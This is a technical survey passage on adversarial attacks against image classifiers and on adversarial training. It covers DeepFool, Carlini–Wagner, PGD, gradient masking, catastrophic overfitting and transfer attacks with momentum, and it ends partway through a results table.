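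DeepFool estimates where the decision boundaries are, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary. The attack usually needed fewer than three rounds. It is greedy: each round takes the shortest step available at that point, which may not lead to the smallest perturbation overall.

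Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. But this comparison favored DeepFool in two ways. FGSM is designed for ℓ∞, not ℓ2, and it was given a single ε for all images, chosen so that 90% of them were misclassified, while DeepFool could stop early on easy images. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller. FGSM still used a single ε for all images, so even that figure probably overstates DeepFool's advantage.

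### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner published their attack in August 2016, together with its use against defensive distillation, a leading defense at the time, which it broke. They returned to the objective that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, which adds the size of the change to a loss for the target class, and tested which version of it worked best. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes

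‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where *f* measures how far the image is from being assigned to the target class *t*. They compared seven choices for *f* and settled on a margin between logits:

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and the target is "ship". Then *f* is 2. With κ = 0, *f* falls to zero when the "ship" logit equals the highest of the other logits, and after that the optimizer works only to reduce the size of the change. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the "ship" logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident error.

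The choice of *f* affected both the attack's success rate and the size of the perturbation. On MNIST with random targets, the attack always succeeded with either cross-entropy or the logit margin, but the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin. With the same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded on only 44% of the images.

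Carlini and Wagner attribute these differences to the softmax function. A probability close to zero hardly changes when its logit rises a little, so a loss that depends on probabilities can be almost flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. In one case the average gradient grew from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ along the way. A constant *c* large enough to start the search is about a million times too large later, so the size of the change to the image has almost no effect on the search.

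On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit rose almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. This fits the weaker form of the linear explanation, which allows the gradient to vary from place to place as long as the total effect grows steadily.

The optimizer must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel of the altered image in terms of a new variable *w*:

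x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any *w* gives a valid pixel, so the optimizer can change *w* freely. For example, *w* = 0 gives 0.5 and *w* = 2 gives 0.98.

The constant *c* balances the two terms, as in the 2013 attack, but here it multiplies the loss, so too high a value makes the change to the image larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 optimization steps in each, to look for the smallest *c* that worked. They then rounded the pixels to whole gray levels and, where rounding made the attack fail, adjusted one pixel at a time to restore it.

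The ℓ∞ version needed another change because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent on the norm reduces that entry while others grow, so the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all entries fell below it.

They then compared this version with FGSM and BIM, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives the average ℓ∞ size of the successful perturbations on a 0–1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

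| Dataset and target | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| ImageNet, random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, least likely | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

FGSM almost never produced a chosen class on ImageNet at any ε, although it easily caused misclassification. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from taking many steps, since BIM did nearly as well as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The latter's more elaborate search helped mainly on ImageNet. In ℓ2, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations for the easiest target class were 1.6 times smaller than DeepFool's on MNIST and 5 times smaller on CIFAR-10.

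### How close do these attacks come to the true minimum?

For very small networks, researchers can compare an attack's result with the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) using Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance of an input or proves that none exists. Running Reluplex in a binary search over distances gives the smallest one to any desired precision. They tested an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units on ten digits, targeting all nine wrong classes for each.

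Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches before timing out. In those cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations averaging 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average improvement was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found. The attack had followed the gradient away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, but taking a small step toward the known best answer did.

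The result is more reassuring about averages than about single images. It also covers only a tiny network, and mostly the easier cases. Over all 90 searches, including the unfinished ones, the attack's average perturbation was 0.063. The method handles a few hundred units at most, so nobody can use it to run the same check on an ImageNet classifier.

### PGD and the strongest first-order attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to fixed budgets and asked whether a simple iterative attack might already be close to the best possible. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

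1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Take a step of size α along the sign of the loss gradient.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region, that is, move it to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point if desired, and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

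In ℓ∞, projection is the same as clipping each pixel, so PGD without the random start is BIM. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, has a single true-or-false setting that turns on the random start, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). For an ℓ2 budget, projection scales down every entry of the perturbation by the same factor, which is 0.8 if the perturbation has length 5 and the budget is 4.

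The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, points where every small move lowers the loss, and an attack can get stuck at any of them. To test whether some are much worse for the classifier than others, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on networks with and without adversarial training. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers.

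The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect random points within the budget to be, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. There were many separate maxima of almost equal height.

Mądry and colleagues argued from this that PGD is close to the strongest first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradients. They reasoned that if 100,000 runs found nothing much better than a typical run did, any better maximum must be hard to reach by following gradients. A network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand other gradient-based attacks too. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an attacker with unlimited power could.

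The argument is a conjecture backed by experiments, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. Similar losses also do not guarantee the same classification. If the final losses for an image cluster around the level at which the classifier errs, a slightly better run can succeed where others failed, as their MNIST results show. At ε = 0.3, an adversarially trained network classified 95.6% of the images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

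*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but accuracy fell to 52.9% when an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, added 1,000 random restarts. Mosbach used 1,000 test images, so chance could account for a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

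The evidence also comes from particular networks and from one loss, cross-entropy. A defense can reshape the loss so that its gradients no longer help an attack find adversarial examples. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes models that looked more robust than they were under PGD with default settings, until the evaluators tried many settings and many restarts. The argument also does not cover attacks that do not follow gradients.

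### What the extra computation buys

Each step of FGSM, BIM or PGD takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. BIM and PGD need much more computation per image than FGSM because they take many steps instead of one.

| Attack and settings | Pairs of forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| BIM, ε = 8/255 | 10 |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start (CIFAR-10) | 20 |
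| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts (MNIST) | 2,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2, 20 values of *c* | up to 200,000 |

DeepFool is hard to place in the table because each of its few rounds needs a gradient for every class it considers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it at about 4 to 10 times as long as FGSM.

These differences make older comparisons hard to trust, since an attack may look stronger only because it used more computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 attack implementations with a common limit of 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They then scored each attack by how closely it matched, across all perturbation budgets, the smallest perturbations that any attack had found for each image. A score of 100% means that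 it matched them on every image.

In ℓ∞, BIM still came within about three points of the best attack on both datasets, scoring 94.6% on five CIFAR-10 models and 98% on four ImageNet models. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10, using about 60 passes per image, including the search for ε. The Foolbox version of DeepFool scored only 46.8%, below FGSM. This reverses their 2015 ranking, probably in part because FGSM now had its own ε for each image and four of the five models had defenses. The ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5%, no better than FGSM. Its nested searches probably need many more passes than the limit allowed.

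Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks normalize the gradient, for instance by taking its sign, so that a small gradient does not lead to a small step. The attacks that ranked first also reduced their step size as they ran. Scores also depended on the implementation. One library's variant of PGD used five random starts instead of one, ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets, and scored about 26% in ℓ1, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Restarts are therefore worthwhile only when the evaluator has the compute to run enough of them. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

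FGSM is best understood as a test of how sensitive a network is to a small change in the direction that looks worst from the original image. It takes little enough computation to run on every image in a large dataset. Carlini, Katz and colleagues note that its inventors designed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to produce the best adversarial examples.

Accuracy under FGSM can badly overestimate worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 pixel scale. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray image, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

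FGSM can also give misleading measurements of changes in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a drop in robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool detected. Iterative attacks give much better estimates of the worst case, although their results depend on the loss function, the number of steps and the starting points.

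## Training experiments: learning to resist one-step attacks

FGSM is too weak to measure worst-case accuracy reliably, but its speed makes it attractive for training. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network throughout training and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Each adjustment changes the network's weak points, so the trainer has to keep making new adversarial examples. The first such experiment on ImageNet used more than 100 million of them.

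Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, S is the set of permitted perturbations, and L is the loss on image *x* with label *y*. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the expression is close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation of a training image can cause an error.

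Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so the trainer runs an attack and uses its result instead. Danskin's theorem partly justifies this, because it implies that, for smooth functions, a weight update that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and attacks find the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

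With this substitution, training minimizes a lower bound on the true maximum loss, because the loss an attack reaches cannot exceed that maximum. The bound falls if the permitted perturbations become less harmful, but it can also fall without any gain in robustness if the attack gets worse at finding the harmful ones.

### ImageNet in November 2016

Earlier experiments with adversarial training had used small datasets such as MNIST. In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with 50 machines, each processing 32 images per update. They replaced 16 of the 32 with adversarial versions made using the current weights, and each of these counted 0.3 times as much as a clean image in the loss. Inception v3 uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals according to their average and spread within a batch. They found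 it important to mix clean and adversarial images in every batch.

The training attack took one step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. Networks trained with a fixed ε resisted attacks only at that ε, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new value for each image, between 0 and 16 gray levels, with small values more common. The table shows the resulting network's accuracy, with an ordinary network in the last column for comparison.

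| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Ordinary network, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 27.2% |
| BIM | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The network kept about 74% accuracy against the attack used in training and lost less than one point on clean images. It also resisted the other one-step attacks tested. But when the training attack took many small steps, accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 3.0%, only about 600 more correct answers out of 50,000 than the ordinary network gave. Under BIM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

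Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples from iterative attacks. This took much more computation, lowered accuracy on clean images and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

The proportion of altered images in each batch mattered less. Under the one-step attack at ε = 16, accuracy was 65.8% with 4 altered images out of 32 and 75.4% with 16 altered images. Altering all 32 raised it only to 75.8% and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points.

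### Larger networks gain more

To measure the effect of size, Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. They divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means the attack had no effect. Among ordinary networks, those of intermediate size had the best ratio. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio for one-step attacks kept rising with size and came close to 1 with twice the usual number of filters. For iterative attacks it mostly rose too, but no network came near 1.

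Mądry and colleagues found that network size also mattered in training against PGD. Their smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to give the same answer for every image, although it could classify digits after ordinary training. They explained that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary, because the whole cube of permitted variants around each image has to fall on the correct side, not just the image itself.

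The one-step results from ImageNet are harder to interpret because a larger network can represent a more complicated decision boundary but also has more ways to make the training attack fail.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. The network correctly classified 76.6% of the clean images and 88.7% of the attacked images at ε = 8. Because the attack raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, it was clearly not producing worst-case perturbations.

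They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true class, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on the true label. A single step is such a simple and predictable change that a network can learn to recognize the pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

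The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, they found that it had leaked labels too, for 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because, at most values of ε, the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

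They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. An evaluator can instead use the class the network predicts, or target another class, such as the least likely one. This stops the leak but does not make a one-step attack strong. The 74.5% in the table above comes from an attack that never used the true label.

### Gradient masking

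A network can also defeat a one-step attack by changing its own gradients. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 8 gray levels, and the loss rises from 0.1 at −8 to 0.5 at the original value and 3.0 at +8. FGSM follows the upward slope and adds 8, so the training loss is 3.0. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the loss at +8, which makes the network more robust. But it can also put a small bend in the loss curve that reverses the slope at the original value. FGSM then subtracts 8 and the training loss falls to 0.1, while the loss at +8 is still 3.0.

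The bend is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients point the attack in the wrong direction although adversarial examples still exist nearby. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that both outcomes minimize the one-step training loss if the network is flexible enough, and they tested which had happened in the Inception v3 network from 2016.

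On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients were longer than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10 on average), so its loss was not flat around the images, but the gradients pointed in less useful directions for the attack.

In the one-pixel example, an attacker who starts a few gray levels higher gets past the bend. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea to build an attack. It first adds or subtracts half the budget at each pixel, at random, then computes one gradient at the new point and takes a step along its sign with the other half. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256. All the gradient steps aim at the least likely class.

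| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Replacing half of the attack's single gradient step with random changes more than doubled the trained network's error rate. This caused more errors than taking two gradient steps, so near the image a random direction was more useful to the attack than the gradient.

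Adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network, Inception v4, gave a further sign of masking. They caused an error rate of 36.3% on the trained network, although an attacker with full access to that network should do at least as well as one without it. Kurakin and colleagues had expected their training to help against such indirect attacks, because iterative examples rarely transferred between networks.

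Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It trains a network partly on adversarial examples computed on other networks with fixed weights, so the network cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. With three such fixed networks, the one-step attack again reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost as much as on an ordinary network. This removed much of the masking, but white-box attacks that used several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before.

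### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack in training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they replaced every training image with the result of seven PGD steps of two gray levels each, from a random start. The network's test accuracy was:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, about eight points higher than after adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only about ten points from FGSM to 20-step PGD, whereas the 2016 ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 3.0% between one-step and multi-step attacks. The datasets differ, but Mądry and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with the same perturbation budget, and these had no robustness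 to PGD. FGSM training worked better for smaller budgets, because FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD.

Curving the loss surface near an image is much less useful against projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a new random point each time and recomputes the gradient at every step. Training against PGD takes more computation, and seven PGD steps before each weight update make it about eight times as long. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, timed training with the code of Mądry and colleagues at almost 83 hours on a single graphics card.

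### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues returned to one-step training but kept PGD's random start. For each image, their method takes one PGD step of size α from a random point within the budget, then updates the weights using the loss on the resulting image. Each update takes two backward passes, one for the pixels and one for the weights, or about twice the computation of ordinary training. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

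| Starting point | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With α = 10/255, the method reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. On ImageNet, 12 hours of training on four graphics cards produced a network with 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 61% on clean images. At 4/255, accuracy was 30% under PGD and 55% on clean images. The fastest earlier method, "free" adversarial training, had needed about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Free training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the pixels and the weights.

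The random start accounts for only part of the drop in training time from 83 hours to six minutes. Wong and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic, and they raised and then lowered the learning rate during training, which sharply reduced the number of passes through the data. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so single-step training was a little less than three times as fast. Given 69 minutes, PGD training reached 50.7%, well above the best one-step result.

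Because gradient masking had previously made one-step training look more effective than it was, they also checked small MNIST networks with a solver that computes exact robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, this accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so these networks, at least, were actually robust. The solver could not finish at ε = 0.3 or for networks trained on larger datasets.

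### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table of CIFAR-10 results come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. At first, one-step training makes the network moderately robust. Then, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD falls to about zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

They suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch, and stopping training when accuracy suddenly drops. With plain FGSM training, this produced a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD. But its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, 14 points below the fully trained network's, because training had stopped early.

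Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety. Plain FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, so the network might learn to resist only such perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by setting every value of the perturbations in PGD training to +ε or −ε. The networks reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

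They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, the changes at ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255 have a root mean square of about 7/255, which makes the linear estimate behind FGSM more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start nearly matched the random-start version, at 45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping. The random start raised the largest budget at which training succeeded only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero.

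To follow the collapse directly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction, as it does if the loss is linear there, and a value near 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. In a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM training, three things happened at around epoch 23:

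| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |

The loss had become so curved around the images that FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, as Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2017. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the same effect in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to its pre-collapse level of 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the effect to particular filters.

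The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random point near it point in different directions. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a perturbation budget of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Other fast methods, including "free" training and PGD training with two steps, also collapsed at larger budgets, so the problem is not limited to training with single-step attacks.

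The ImageNet results do not quite fit this pattern. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255 after three epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so chance may explain the reversal.

### Explanations and cures since 2020

Many later methods make the loss smoother with less computation than GradAlign. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that comparing the network's logits instead of its gradients halved GradAlign's training time and gave better results. It also found that the comparison was unnecessary, because adding noise to the image was enough to keep the loss closer to linear.

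Other researchers have looked for warning signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss it was supposed to raise. A few appear while training still seems normal, and a penalty that limits them can prevent the collapse.

*SORA* compares the direction of the gradient that produces the perturbation with that of the gradient at the altered image. This takes almost no extra computation, because one-step training already computes the first gradient, and the second can come from the backward pass that updates the weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine between the two began to fall about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The method shortens its steps when the gradients are less aligned, and draws a separate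 random step size for each pixel value.

Varying the steps is meant to counter what *SORA* calls epsilon overfitting. One collapsed network trained at 8/255 still resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed at 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016, so they drew ε at random. Even so, their network had almost no resistance to iterative attacks.

Two explanations concern what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. This loss may be a consequence of the collapse as much as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern planted in its training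 data. The comparison fits label leaking well, because in label leaking the perturbation reveals the correct label.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training does not undo the damage. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training, along with a running average of the weights dominated by roughly the last 2,000 updates. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout that period.

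Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Since the robust and collapsed networks have nearly the same training loss, gradient descent on that loss does little to move the weights back toward the robust network. This is direct evidence for the loophole in one-step training, although it comes from a single type of network on CIFAR-10.

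### How the fast methods compare

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, training schedules and data differ. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) therefore used more than 20 methods to train networks under the same conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs with a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
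|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT (penalizes changes in output) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The best one-step methods came within half a point of PGD training in less than half the time. PGD training reached only 44.3% without weight averaging, so the claim that fast methods can surpass it depends on the version used for comparison.

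The benchmark results also don't show some of the collapses, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. A network that collapsed halfway through was therefore scored on its performance before the collapse. This probably affected the figures for plain FGSM. Even with this selection, the random-start results varied by more than five points between runs.

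Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT reached only 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for PGD with averaged weights. Pan traced a similar failure to NuAT's penalty, which helps on CIFAR-10 but is too strong for harder datasets. This weakens the case for fast training, since searching for new settings on every dataset uses up some of the time saved.

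Pan's own method combines that penalty, at a strength that varies by dataset, with a safeguard. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value, the trainer resets the weights to their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, compared with none of the four that used it. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half as long as PGD training.

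The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%. The safeguard also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the safeguard would not have triggered.

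## Transfer experiments: attacking a model through another model

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradients but can often obtain another classifier for the same task. The attacker runs a white-box attack on this substitute, or source model, and submits the altered images to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that when such an attack makes one network misclassify an image, other networks often misclassify it too. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around the same image.

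### Which images count

In November 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four ImageNet networks. Two were Inception v3 models that started from different random weights, one was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was Inception v4. For each pair, they altered 1,000 images using one network (the source) and classified them with both that network and the other (the target). They kept only the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that the target also misclassifies.

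Suppose the source classifies 780 of the 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 500 of those. If the target also misclassifies 250 of the 500 altered images, the transfer rate is 50%. Another measure is the target's error rate on all 1,000 altered images, but that figure includes images on which the attack failed and images that the target gets wrong without any attack. The table gives both measures at ε = 16 gray levels, as ranges over the twelve pairs of different networks.

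| Attack | Source's error rate, all images | Transfer rate | Target's error rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The choice of measure matters most for the least-likely-class attack. Its unfiltered error rate is 27–35%, but most of that is ordinary error, since an ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images. Even the transfer rate of 9–15% is probably too high, because its definition does not require the target to have classified the clean image correctly. FGSM's lead over BIM is also much smaller in the unfiltered error rate. The transfer rate is the better measure for an attacker who can test images on the substitute and discard the failures, and the unfiltered error rate is better for one who has to use every image.

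Transfer rates rose with the perturbation budget ε. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of adversarial images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%. A larger budget can therefore help a black-box attacker even when it barely improves white-box results.

The attacks that worked best on the source model transferred worst to other models. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model. They suggested that iterative attacks might overfit the source model by exploiting details of its weights that other networks do not share, but they did not test this.

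### Overfitting and momentum

Dong and colleagues tested whether iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit the source model. They used 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, so every error was due to the attack. They ran BIM on Inception v3 with 1 to 10 steps, keeping ε at 16. Success against the other networks gradually fell as the number of steps grew, which is what the overfitting explanation predicts.

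Their remedy, the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ∇J(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss at the current image, g₀ is zero, and α is ε divided by the number of steps. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. With μ = 0 the method is BIM. With μ = 1 it adds up all the normalized gradients so far, and this setting transferred best.

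Suppose the normalized gradient at one pixel is +3, +2 and −1 in three successive steps, in arbitrary units. BIM raises the pixel twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the running totals of the gradient are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel all three times.

Dong and colleagues also attacked several source networks at once by averaging their logits, which worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. The table shows the percentage of images that each target misclassified. "Robust Inception v3" was trained with ensemble adversarial training, a method Tramèr and colleagues had proposed.

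| Source | Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
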